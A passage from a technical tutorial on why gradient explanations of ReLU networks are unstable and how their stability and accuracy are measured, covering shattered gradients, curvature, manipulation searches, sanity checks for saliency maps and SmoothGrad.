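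The average slope over a visible step varies much less than the derivative. Over a distance $\Delta$, the wave can change the average slope by at most $0.002/\Delta$. For a step of 0.1, the average slope is between 0.98 and 1.02, even when the derivative at the starting point is $6$ or $-4$.

Ordinary training losses depend on a network's outputs, not its slopes, so two networks can fit the data equally well and have gradients of opposite sign. With a few dozen units, a deep network could produce a triangle wave, whose slope alternates in sign, on the interval from 0 to 1. Hanin and Rolnick reproduce the sawtooth construction that does this, but slight noise in the weights would destroy most of the wave. The example shows that such networks are possible, but not whether training produces anything like them.

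### Shattered gradients

One explanation is depth. Balduzzi and colleagues plotted the slope of untrained networks with one input and 200 ReLU units per hidden layer, at 256 evenly spaced inputs between $-2$ and $2$. With one hidden layer, the slope drifted like a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar slopes. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the one before. They call this loss of similarity "shattering".

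Their proof counts the open routes from the input to the output, meaning those whose units are all on. Different routes have unrelated random weights, so the gradients at two inputs are correlated only through the routes that are open at both. Suppose half the units in each layer are on at each input, and a quarter are on at both. Then half of the units that are on at the first input are also on at the second. A route through $L$ layers has to meet this condition $L$ times, so the correlation is

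$$\frac{1}{2^L}.$$

For ten layers, this is less than 0.001.

Residual links slow the decline in correlation because they let the gradient bypass each layer through a path that no unit can switch off. In a residual network, the correlation falls as $(3/4)^L$ without batch normalisation, but only as about $1/\sqrt{L}$ with it. For such a network with batch normalisation and 100 layers, the model predicts a correlation of 0.1, or 0.7 if each block's contribution is divided by ten. In a plain network of the same depth, the correlation is indistinguishable from zero.

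Balduzzi and colleagues found a similar pattern in convolutional networks of 2 to 50 layers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. As the networks got deeper, the gradients for different images lost their common structure much faster without residual links than with them.

This only partly explains unstable explanations. The figure of $1/2^L$ applies to typical pairs of inputs, but when two photographs are nearly identical, far more than a quarter of the units are on for both. Explanations for a frog and a lorry should differ, so a low correlation between them is not a defect. The theorem also assumes random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to decrease during training. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still describes shattering as a known property of deep networks that grows with depth. That claim may need more caution, because in the trained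 residual networks that Szymkowiak and colleagues measured, depth barely affected how soon the linear prediction failed.

### Directions that the data leave free

Another explanation concerns where the training data lie. Photographs make up a tiny fraction of all possible combinations of pixel values. Researchers often assume that these images lie on a curved surface, the data manifold, which has far fewer dimensions than the $D$ input features. Because the training examples lie on this surface, training constrains how the output changes along it, but does not directly constrain how the output would change if an input left it.

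Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) prove in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* that, for any classifier with bounded derivatives and any target explanation, another classifier exists with the same outputs everywhere on the manifold and an explanation close to the target. If the manifold has $d$ dimensions, the input has $D$, and the entries of both gradients lie between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, the mean squared difference from the target is at most $d/D$. For images of 784 pixels that vary in only 20 independent ways, this bound would be about 0.026.

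In their credit example, a bank scores applicants by $0.9 \times \text{gender} + 0.1 \times \text{income}$, with gender coded as $1$ for men and $-1$ for women, so the score discriminates heavily against women. The bank then adds a third feature, taxes paid, which always equals 0.4 times income. Since $0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{taxes}$ is zero for every applicant, the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing any decision. The coefficients become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and $-1{,}000$ for taxes, so gender now looks negligible.

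The altered score is linear, so its gradient is the same at every input. The example therefore shows that a gradient can be arbitrary without being unstable. Explanations become unstable in this way only if the free part of the gradient varies between regions, and the training loss does not prevent that. Small random changes to an image almost certainly move it off the manifold, so they test the network mainly where the data constrain it least.

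Derivatives that a model's behaviour on data does not determine may still carry useful information. *How to track your tangent space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) studied a related question in language models, using a tool that reads a model's internal state through averaged derivatives. The paper proved that, under mild conditions, the derivatives in directions that leave the model's usual internal states can change freely without affecting its outputs. But removing these directions from the tool made its readings substantially worse, so the derivatives there did carry useful information. Transformers are generally not piecewise linear, so this is only indirect evidence about ReLU networks.

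### Curvature

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) describe the problem geometrically in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*. The inputs for which the network gives the same output form a surface called a level set, and the gradient is perpendicular to this surface. If the surface bends sharply, a small move along it can change the gradient greatly without changing the output.

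In the worked example, the inputs near $(1, 1)$ with an output of 3 form a bent line. It follows $x_1 + x_2 = 2$ where $x_1 < x_2$, and $-x_1 + 3x_2 = 2$ on the other side. The gradient turns by 63 degrees at the bend.

A sharp bend has infinite curvature, so Dombrowski and colleagues replaced ReLU with softplus, a smooth function with an adjustable sharpness $\beta$:

$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right).$$

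As $\beta$ increases, softplus approaches ReLU. Let $n(x)$ be the gradient divided by its length, and let $d_g(p, q)$ be the shortest distance between two inputs $p$ and $q$ along the level set. If the gradient does not vanish nearby, then

$$\lVert n(p) - n(q) \rVert \le |\lambda_{\max}|\, d_g(p, q) \le \beta C\, d_g(p, q),$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature in the area and $C$ depends on the network's weights. The distance along a crumpled surface can be much longer than the straight-line distance, which leaves more room for the gradient to turn.

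Curvature accounts well for explanations that change while the output stays nearly the same. Dombrowski and colleagues found small image changes that drastically altered the explanation but typically moved the output by only about 0.001. The bound guarantees stability when curvature is low, but explanations can be stable even when curvature is high. The bound also grows without limit as softplus approaches ReLU, so it gives no finite guarantee for a ReLU network. The bends are the jumps in the previous formula described another way, so curvature does not explain why training leaves so many of them near the data.

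### The number of features

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, blame high dimension together with non-linearity. Their simplest model is a single smooth unit, $S(x) = g(w \cdot x)$. When the input changes by a small $\delta$, each gradient entry changes, relative to its original size, by approximately

$$\frac{g''(w \cdot x)}{g'(w \cdot x)}\; w \cdot \delta.$$

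If every feature changes by $\epsilon$, with signs matching those of $w$, then $w \cdot \delta = \epsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$. When the weights are all about the same size and $w$ has a Euclidean length of 1, this is about $\epsilon\sqrt{D}$. It comes to $28\epsilon$ for an MNIST image and $518\epsilon$ for the colour image with 268,203 features, so many individually invisible changes add up to a large one.

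The second derivative of ReLU is zero away from its boundary, but a similar argument applies. As in the $\ell_\infty$ margin formula, changing each feature by at most $\epsilon$ can shift a hidden unit's value by $\epsilon \lVert g_j \rVert_1$, so with more features, such a change can push the input across more boundaries.

In the single-unit model, however, every gradient entry changes by the same factor, so the features keep their order of importance. A different feature can become the most important only if the network has several units with different weights that respond differently to the change in input.

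The $\sqrt{D}$ factor also requires carefully chosen signs. With random signs, most of the changes cancel and $w \cdot \delta$ is typically about $\epsilon$, whatever the number of features. Yet Ghorbani and colleagues found that after random changes of 8 grey levels per pixel to an ImageNet photograph, fewer than 30% of its 1,000 most important pixels remained in the top 1,000. Something besides the $\sqrt{D}$ factor must explain this, perhaps a high density of boundaries with large jumps. They also found that explanations were less fragile for the smaller CIFAR-10 images than for ImageNet, as their account predicts, but they used a different network for each dataset.

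### A recent test

These explanations are compatible, but they point to different causes. Balduzzi and colleagues' theory predicts that the gradients of plain networks become less stable with depth, while the curvature bound suggests that a softer activation function should make them more stable even at the same depth. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues varied such choices in trained convolutional networks and measured how grainy the gradient maps were (*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, 2025).

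Mehrpanah and colleagues found that a softer version of ReLU gave smoother maps on all four image datasets they tried, which fits the curvature account. Depth had little effect. Batch normalisation made the maps much grainier, while residual links changed them only slightly. They point out that the small effect of residual links needs reconciling with Balduzzi and colleagues' finding that these links reduce gradient noise.

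The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because the two groups measured different things. Mehrpanah and colleagues compared neighbouring pixels within one gradient map, whereas Balduzzi and colleagues compared gradients at different inputs. A grainy map doesn't prove that gradients are unstable, since a linear model with random coefficients has a very grainy map that is the same for every input.

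The result for softer activations also did not hold for every architecture. A vision transformer with ReLU had slightly smoother maps than one with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, although the theory predicts the opposite.

### Noise or a true property of the network

People often call the speckle in a gradient map "noise" and want to remove it. Others object that it correctly describes the network. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) says the speckle may come from features the model has learned or merely from the limits of the method.

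*Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) argues that much of the fine detail in the gradients of image classifiers is noise from max-pooling and from layers that skip pixels. Max-pooling passes the gradient only to the largest value in each patch, which leaves a checkerboard pattern. An untrained ResNet-50 showed a similar trend, so training cannot be the only source. Replacing max-pooling with average pooling reduced the effect.

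Muzellec and colleagues removed the fine detail from the gradient and used the rest to predict how the classifier's output would change. The predictions were nearly as accurate as those from the full gradient, and better than those from shuffled or random gradients. They concluded that the fine detail is uninformative and can be treated as noise.

The full gradient is exact inside the linear region, so their test result must describe steps that leave the region, and it does not settle the question for very small changes. The checkerboard can also be accurate even if it comes from max-pooling. If one value in a patch is the largest, a tiny change to it affects the output and a tiny change to its neighbours does not, as the gradient indicates.

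Ghorbani and colleagues argue instead that the gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at the original and altered inputs, and that the two gradients differ because the network is fragile. Mehrpanah and colleagues likewise attribute the speckle to the network's reliance on fine detail, and warn that smoothing the speckle away produces an explanation of a different function. On a set of photographs in ten classes, their networks with softer activations were less accurate than the ReLU networks, which suggests that some of the fine detail is useful. But ReLU networks also benefit from better-established methods for setting the initial weights, so the comparison may not be entirely fair.

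Part of the roughness may come from a function that all the logits share, which would not affect the classification. The difference between two logits is therefore a better basis for judging roughness.

The triangle wave shows how both views of the gradient can be right. Where the slope is 6, raising $x$ by 0.0001 can raise the output by 0.0006, so the derivative is correct. But removing the wave would change no output by more than 0.001, so someone who wants to know what happens when $x$ rises by 0.1 can reasonably treat it as noise. For a real network, one can average the outputs over very small input changes and check whether the predictions stay the same. If they do, the fine detail is real but the predictions don't depend on it. Otherwise, an explanation that omits the detail misses part of how the network reached its answer.

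## Testing how stable and how accurate an explanation is

A gradient that jumps between linear regions may still be stable enough for a particular purpose. A stability test checks this by comparing the explanation for an input with the explanations for nearby inputs. An accuracy test compares the output changes that the explanation predicts with the changes the network produces. Both tests are necessary because even a perfectly stable explanation can describe the network wrongly.

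### Setting up a stability test

Before testing an explanation, one has to choose which output to explain, how large an input change to consider, and which norm to measure it with. For a classifier, the difference between two logits is the safest output, because the gradient of a single logit may contain an arbitrary part, which cancels in the difference. The size of the change should depend on how people will use the explanation. If a bank rounds income to the nearest £100, its explanations should remain stable under a change of £50. For photographs, one or two grey levels per pixel is a sensible size, since no viewer would notice it, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm is convenient because it limits the change to each pixel separately.

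The next step is to draw random neighbours within that distance, keep those with the same predicted class, and compute the explanation at each. The Euclidean distance between two explanations depends on every change in the coefficients. Spearman's rank correlation depends only on the order of the features, and is 1 if the order stays the same and $-1$ if it reverses. Top-$k$ overlap is the share of the $k$ largest coefficients, by absolute value, that remain among the $k$ largest.

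These measures can disagree. Suppose the original coefficients are $(4, 3.9, -1, 0.5)$.

| New coefficients | Euclidean distance | Rank correlation | Rank correlation of absolute values | Same top feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(8, 7.8, -2, 1)$ | 5.70 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| $(3.9, 4, -1, 0.5)$ | 0.14 | 0.8 | 0.8 | no |
| $(-4, -3.9, 1, -0.5)$ | 11.39 | $-1$ | 1 | yes |

Doubling every coefficient produces a large distance but doesn't change the order. A tiny change can swap the ranks of two features that were almost equal. In the last row every effect has reversed, but the absolute values don't show it. Reporting the distance, the rank correlation and the overlap together guards against these mistakes, as long as the rank correlation uses signed values.

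In the worked example, if both features vary by up to 0.1 around $(1, 0.9)$, seven-eighths of the neighbours have the same coefficients as the original point, $(-2, 6)$. The other eighth lie beyond the line $x_1 = x_2$ and have the coefficients $(2, 2)$, which are a Euclidean distance of 5.66 from $(-2, 6)$. A random sample of ten neighbours would include none from beyond the line about a quarter of the time, and the explanation would then look perfectly stable. The number of neighbours and the share whose explanation changed are therefore worth reporting along with the largest change.

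### The local Lipschitz estimate

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed a single number for stability. Write $\phi(x)$ for the explanation at $x$. Their local Lipschitz estimate is the largest change in the explanation per unit of change in the input:

$$\hat L(x) = \max_{\lVert x' - x \rVert \le \epsilon} \frac{\lVert \phi(x') - \phi(x) \rVert_2}{\lVert x' - x \rVert_2}.$$

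They compared seven explanation methods, including the gradient, LIME and SHAP. SHAP credits each feature with its average effect when added to subsets of the other features. Each input value could vary by up to 0.1. They searched for the maximum by Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose the next input to try, because most of the methods have no convenient derivative. They allowed 200 tries per input, or 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. For categorical features, where small changes make no sense, they compared only real test cases that lay close together.

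All the methods were sensitive to small changes in images of handwritten digits, LIME most of all. Methods that alter the input and observe the output were generally less stable than those based on gradients. For a photograph of a bull mastiff, the search found a nearly indistinguishable copy. A residual network gave the two images almost the same probability, 0.7308 for the original and 0.7307 for the copy, but their gradient maps looked very different. The search took so much computation on photographs that it was run on only a few.

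The ranking of methods is weaker evidence than these pairs of explanations, because multiplying all of a method's attributions by ten also multiplies its estimate by ten, and the seven methods produce different kinds of quantities.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also ask whether an explanation should be stable when the model itself is not. They suggest that someone debugging a model may want to see every influence on the output, even the erratic ones, while someone studying the phenomenon behind the data needs the influences that persist across nearby inputs.

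For the gradient of a ReLU network, the estimate has a more basic problem, which is that it depends on how close the input is to a boundary. The numerator is zero within the region and jumps at the boundary. At $(1, 0.9)$ the nearest boundary is 0.071 away, so the estimate is $5.66/0.071 = 80$. Moving the input closer to this boundary increases the estimate without limit, although the gradients on the two sides don't change.

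| Input | Distance to boundary | Local Lipschitz estimate | Largest change within 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0.9)$ | 0.071 | 80 | 5.66 |
| $(1, 0.99)$ | 0.0071 | 800 | 5.66 |
| $(1, 0.999)$ | 0.00071 | 8,000 | 5.66 |

### Distortion at a fixed radius

The last column of the table avoids the problem by leaving out the division. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) calls this measure max-sensitivity:

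$$S_r(x) = \max_{\lVert x' - x \rVert \le r} \lVert \phi(x') - \phi(x) \rVert.$$

Distortion within a fixed distance is always finite if the explanation is bounded, as the gradient of a ReLU network is. Lee and colleagues also measured this distortion when they tested their training method on photographs from the Caltech-256 collection.

Max-sensitivity computed at one radius can still miss a jump in the explanation just outside that radius. At $(1, 0.9)$, it is 0 for a Euclidean radius of 0.07 and 5.66 for a radius of 0.08. Computing it at several radii shows about how far the input can move before the explanation jumps.

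Max-sensitivity and the Lipschitz estimate give almost the same information when neighbours are sampled at random in many dimensions. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) estimated both from 50 random neighbours of each of 100 photographs, varying every input value by up to 0.1. For ResNet-101, a piecewise linear classifier, the max-sensitivity of each long-established method was about 22.4 times its Lipschitz estimate. That is almost exactly the length of a random change to 150,528 values, $\sqrt{150{,}528 \times 0.1^2/3} = 22.4$. All the neighbours were about equally far away, so dividing by the distance added no information, and none was close enough for the ratio to become very large.

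A maximum also gives one bad neighbour as much weight as a thousand. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, define a method's "astuteness" as a probability instead:

$$A_{r,\lambda} = P\left[\lVert \phi(x') - \phi(x) \rVert \le \lambda \lVert x' - x \rVert \;\middle|\; \lVert x' - x \rVert \le r\right],$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are two random inputs from the data. An astuteness of 0.95 means that 95% of close pairs have explanations within the chosen limit. Khan and colleagues prove that a model whose output usually changes slowly also has stable SHAP explanations. If the output changes by at most $L$ times the Euclidean distance for most close pairs, SHAP with $d$ features meets the limit $\lambda = 2\sqrt{d}\,L$ with a probability that, under suitable conditions, is nearly as high.

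Gradients have no such guarantee. The function with the triangle wave in the previous section never has a slope steeper than 6, but its gradient can change by 10 between two inputs that are arbitrarily close. A slowly changing output therefore guarantees stable explanations from methods that compare outputs, but not from methods that differentiate them.

### Searching for the worst neighbour

Random neighbours show the typical change in an explanation but may miss the largest one. Gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves the input in the direction that increases the difference between the explanations, fails to find it for a ReLU network. The explanation is already a first derivative, so gradient ascent requires the network's second derivatives. These are zero within a linear region, where the coefficients are constant, and do not exist on a boundary.

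A common remedy is to replace ReLU with softplus during the search. How much this helps depends on the sharpness $\beta$. In the worked example, where $z_2 = 0.1$, the second derivative of softplus is about 2 for $\beta = 10$, which indicates that the unit will soon switch. For $\beta = 100$ it is only 0.005, which gives the search almost no information. But a very soft activation function changes the network so much that the search may move in the wrong direction, so it is sensible to try several values of $\beta$ and evaluate every candidate on the original network.

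Gradient-free methods such as Bayesian optimisation don't need a substitute network, but they work poorly with thousands of features. For a small network, one can also calculate the nearest boundaries between linear regions and compute the coefficients just across each one.

Ghorbani and colleagues used the softplus approach to get the fragility results in the previous section. They took 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, labelled correctly, and explained each prediction with three methods. The first was the gradient of the predicted class's logit. The second was Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference image to the actual one and multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. The third was DeepLIFT, which takes the difference in output between the reference and actual images and passes it back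 through the layers in proportion to differences in the units' activations. They took the absolute values of the resulting scores and divided them by their total, so the results ignore changes of sign and overall scale.

As a baseline, they raised or lowered every pixel at random by a fixed amount. They then ran three kinds of search with the same limit on how much each pixel could change. One reduced the importance of the pixels that had ranked highest, one moved the importance map's centre of mass as far as possible, and one shifted importance into a chosen area. Each search ran for 300 steps and, among the images that kept their original label, returned the one whose explanation had changed most.

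After random changes of 8 grey levels, the overlap averaged less than 30% across the photographs for each of the three methods. Two random sets of 1,000 pixels from a 224-by-224 image would share about 2%. The searches aimed at the top pixels and at the centre of mass reduced overlap and rank correlation far more than random changes did, and the two searches were about equally effective. The network's confidence hardly changed. Integrated Gradients was the hardest method to disturb, though the searches succeeded against it too. In one photograph of a trailer truck, a change of at most 8 grey levels moved the explanation from the truck to a cloud above it.

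The measures gave different results here as well. The random changes replaced most of the top 1,000 pixels but did not substantially alter the overall shape of the maps. The shift in the centre of mass matched the visible changes best. A low overlap may therefore mean only that importance has moved among neighbouring pixels, which matters little to someone who wants to know which object the classifier relied on.

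A search for adversarial examples would not have found these images reliably, so finding the nearby input that changes an explanation most requires a separate search. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Ghorbani and colleagues compared the direction that changes the gradient fastest with the direction that changes the score fastest, and found that the two were roughly perpendicular.

Myana and colleagues ran a more recent search of this kind, with 100 steps from each of three random starting points. They used softplus only to choose the directions and took all their measurements on the original networks. For Integrated Gradients on ResNet-101, the search found a median change of 2.04, compared with 0.69 for the largest of 50 random changes under the same limit. So even a test with 50 random changes can underestimate the worst case by a factor of about three.

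### The scale of a stability score

Myana and colleagues were testing their own method, ERIG, a variant of Integrated Gradients that converts squared gradients into weights adding up to 1 across the image. Their results show how much a score can depend on its scale. They also computed a relative measure, the percentage change in the explanation divided by the percentage change in the input:

$$\frac{\lVert \phi(x') - \phi(x) \rVert \,/\, \lVert \phi(x) \rVert}{\lVert x' - x \rVert \,/\, \lVert x \rVert}.$$

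| Method on ResNet-101 | Max-sensitivity | Relative measure |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.687 | 30.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.139 | 102.3 |
| ERIG | 0.000086 | 1.07 |

ERIG looks about 8,000 times as stable as Integrated Gradients by max-sensitivity but only 28 times as stable by the relative measure. The larger figure is mostly due to ERIG's attributions being smaller numbers. SmoothGrad is about five times as stable as Integrated Gradients by one measure but less than a third as stable by the other. Comparisons between methods should use the relative measure or put the explanations on a common scale first.

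ERIG also has a temperature setting. Raising it spreads the weights more evenly and makes the maps more stable, but at high temperatures the maps no longer separate informative pixels from uninformative ones.

Stability measures that divide by the change in output can give different results from those based on the input. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) compared ordinary classifiers with classifiers trained on adversarial examples. When noise was added to the images, the gradient maps of the adversarially trained networks changed less. But their relative output stability, which divides the change in the explanation by the change in the output, rose from 11.03 to 13.12 on FashionMNIST and from 2.33 to 2.55 on CIFAR-10, where lower is better. Part of the rise may occur because adversarial training makes the outputs change less, which shrinks the denominator.

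### Predicting the change in output

An accuracy test repeats the quick check of an extracted model with input changes large enough to matter to the user. In the worked example, the gradient at $(1, 0.9)$ predicts that moving to $(1, 1.1)$ will raise the output by $6 \times 0.2 = 1.2$, but the output rises by only 0.8.

Averaging the squared error over many changes $\delta$ gives the measure known as infidelity:

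$$\mathbb{E}_\delta\left[\left(\phi(x) \cdot \delta - \left(f(x + \delta) - f(x)\right)\right)^2\right].$$

Suppose the only changes of interest raise or lower $x_2$ by 0.2. The output then rises by 0.8 or falls by 1.2. The last column below shows each explanation's error divided by the average squared change in output, so an explanation that predicts no change scores 100%.

| Coefficient of $x_2$ | Predicted changes | Infidelity | Share missed |
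|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (gradient) | $1.2,\ -1.2$ | 0.08 | 8% |
| 5 (average slope) | $1.0,\ -1.0$ | 0.04 | 4% |
| 0 | $0,\ 0$ | 1.04 | 100% |

The gradient is exact for changes of up to 0.1, but for changes of 0.2, a coefficient of 5 has half the gradient's error. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the general result that, for a given distribution of changes, the explanation with the lowest infidelity is a least-squares fit, which amounts to a smoothed gradient around the input. Smoothing an explanation also makes it more stable, as measured by max-sensitivity, and under certain conditions no less accurate, as measured by infidelity.

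The result depends on which input changes are tested. Random changes to every pixel mainly test how the network responds to noise, which may be irrelevant to a reader who wants to know about a particular object. For a credit model, it makes more sense to test changes an applicant could make, such as a higher income or a smaller loan. Plotting the explanation's error against the size of the change shows the largest change for which the explanation is still usable.

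### Stable maps that ignore the network

*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* points out that a constant explanation has the best possible max-sensitivity. Such an explanation gives the same numbers for every input, so it never changes, but it also contains no information about the prediction.

Real methods can have a milder form of this defect. Guided Backpropagation produces clean-looking maps by setting negative gradient entries to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass. In the worked example at $(1, 0.9)$, the sensitivities to the first-layer units are $(2, -4)$. Guided Backpropagation changes them to $(2, 0)$, which gives the coefficients $(2, 2)$ instead of $(-2, 6)$. At $(1, 1.1)$ it also gives $(2, 2)$, which is correct there. The method is stable across this boundary, but it gives the wrong sign for $x_1$ at the first input.

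Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the new maps with the originals. A map that hardly changes can't be explaining what the network learned. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the training set, and compared their maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

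Gradient maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backpropagation maps did not change when Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights, whichever architecture or dataset they used. When the network was trained on shuffled labels, these maps still gave positive importance to most of a handwritten digit. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no trained model. Judging a map by whether it outlines the right object is therefore unreliable.

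"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" explains why gradient maps resemble the output of an edge detector, using a very small network that applies one 3-by-3 filter across the image, then a ReLU, and sums the results. For a given filter, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding units are on. In a uniform part of the image, this pattern is the same around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. The pattern changes at an edge, so the gradient map can show the outline of an object even when the filter's weights are random.

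Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients gave mixed results. The outline of a bird was still visible in their explanations after several blocks of layers had been randomized, because both methods multiply by the input and so partly reproduce the image. The rank correlation between the explanations before and after randomization also stayed high for absolute values, but with signs included it fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

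The role of signs had already caused a dispute. The workshop paper *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo et al., 2018) reported that random and trained networks produced similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied that Integrated Gradients passes the test if the signs are kept. The later paper reports results with and without signs.

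In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object that the results depend on the task. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so the maps for a trained and a random network may both highlight it, and their similarity doesn't show that the method ignores the weights. They designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from a random network's. In one, each image contained a digit and sometimes a shape, and they trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. In another, each image put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. In the examples they show, both Guided Backpropagation and the gradient highlighted the relevant object, and their maps differed from those of a random network.

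This shows that Guided Backpropagation sometimes depends on the weights, but not that its coefficients are accurate. Yona and Greenfeld accept the principle behind the checks, but they are concerned that both methods pass on suitable tasks, which would make the test too weak to distinguish them.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found another problem with the checks, which may partly explain the gradient's good result. The checks reward dissimilarity between maps, so two maps of pure noise score well, and the gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise.

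Randomisation may also change the network less than is assumed in the test. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a residual network, the new logits remained clearly correlated with the original ones, because much of the signal bypassed the layer through the residual link. Strong activations in the untouched lower layers also tend to remain influential. Suppose two groups have the same number of units, but the activations in one are at least ten times those in the other. With random weights, if the stronger group's contribution to the next unit is positive, the chance that the weaker group contributes more is at most about 3%. A faithful explanation should therefore keep some of its original structure after randomisation.

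Binder and colleagues compared the checks with an accuracy test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They blurred the 30 parts of each image that a method rated most important and measured how far the predicted probability fell. Guided Backpropagation did much better than the gradient, which reverses the ranking from the weight-randomisation check. The two results are compatible because blurring moves the input far outside the linear region, and the accuracy test requires only that a method rank the parts of the image well. Guided Backpropagation can rank them well even though its coefficients are wrong for small changes. The blurred images are also unlike the photographs on which the networks trained, and Binder and colleagues note that other ways of altering the photographs would give different scores.

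One recommendation is to use weight randomisation only to test whether a map responds to the weights at all, not to rank the methods that pass. The plain gradient is already known to respond, since its coefficients are sums of products of the weights. The test is more useful for methods that alter the backward pass or process the map afterwards, because a clean map from these methods may reflect the input image more than the network.

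## Averaging gradients over a neighbourhood

Averaging the gradients at many inputs can reduce how much an explanation depends on which linear region the input occupies. SmoothGrad (Smilkov et al., 2017) averages the gradients at many copies of the input with Gaussian noise added. Integrated Gradients averages along a straight line instead. An average usually changes less between nearby inputs than a single gradient does, but it no longer gives the exact coefficients at the original input.

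### The gradient of a blurred network

Let $\varepsilon$ be a vector of independent normal noise with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$ in every feature. Blurring the network means replacing its output at $x$ by the average output around $x$:

$$f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x + \varepsilon)\right].$$

For a ReLU network, averaging and then differentiating gives the same result as differentiating and then averaging, so

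$$\nabla f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla f(x + \varepsilon)\right].$$

SmoothGrad estimates the right-hand side, and therefore the gradient of the blurred network. The boundaries between linear regions don't affect the estimate, because a noisy copy of the input lands exactly on one with probability zero.

With a single hidden layer, averaging the gradient replaces the 0 or 1 in each unit's mask with the probability that the unit is on at a noisy copy of the input. If the input is a Euclidean distance $d$ from the unit's boundary, this probability is $\Phi(d/\sigma)$ for a unit that is on and $\Phi(-d/\sigma)$ for one that is off, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The mask value therefore barely changes when $d$ is much larger than $\sigma$, and is close to 1/2 when $d$ is much smaller. In a deeper network the units' states depend on one another, but the result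 is still an average of the linear regions' coefficients, weighted by the probability that a noisy copy lands in each region.

In the worked example, the point $(1, 1)$ lies on the boundary between the regions whose models have coefficients $(-2, 6)$ and $(2, 2)$. With $\sigma = 0.1$, a noisy copy of this point falls in a region with coefficients $(-2, 6)$ with probability 0.35, $(2, 2)$ with probability 0.46, $(0, 6)$ with probability 0.15 and $(3, 3)$ with probability 0.04. The average gradient is about $(0.33, 4.04)$, which is not the gradient in any of these regions.

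Very little noise is enough to remove very fine detail. The slope of $x$ plus a triangle wave switches between $6$ and $-4$, but averaging it over noise with $\sigma = 0.0005$ gives a slope within 0.003 of 1 everywhere.

Opposite slopes cancel only if the average keeps their signs. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine, Singla and Feizi, 2019) distinguishes SmoothGrad from a quadratic version that averages the squares of the gradient entries. For the triangle wave, the average square is $(36 + 16)/2 = 26$, whose square root is 5.1. The quadratic version keeps the wave's contribution because squared slopes cannot cancel.

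### The same answer from a least-squares fit

SmoothGrad with unlimited samples gives the same coefficients as a linear model fitted by least squares to the outputs at the noisy copies of the input. Agarwal and colleagues prove this in two short steps.

The first uses Stein's lemma, which turns an average derivative into an average of outputs. In one dimension, the normal density $p$ satisfies $p'(e) = -e\,p(e)/\sigma^2$. Integration by parts then gives

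$$\mathbb{E}\left[f'(x+\varepsilon)\right] = -\int f(x+e)\,p'(e)\,de = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\varepsilon f(x+\varepsilon)\right].$$

The same argument works for each feature separately.

The second step finds the best linear fit. Choose $w$ and $b$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(f(x+\varepsilon) - b - w\cdot\varepsilon\right)^2\right].$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives $b = \mathbb{E}[f(x+\varepsilon)]$, the output of the blurred network. Setting the derivatives with respect to $w$ to zero gives $\sigma^2 w = \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon f(x+\varepsilon)]$. The fitted coefficients $w$ are therefore the average gradient.

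The equality requires the function to be continuous, a condition missing from the printed theorem. For example, a decision tree's output has zero gradient almost everywhere, so its average gradient is zero, but a line fitted across one of its jumps has a nonzero slope. ReLU networks are continuous, so the theorem holds for them.

Agarwal and colleagues allow any noise with an invertible covariance matrix, so each feature can have its own noise width, such as £1,000 for income and one year for age, and the noise in related features can be correlated. They also analyse a fit that penalises large coefficients by adding $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$ to the squared error. With equal noise in every feature, the penalty multiplies all the coefficients by $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\lambda)$, which preserves their order and signs.

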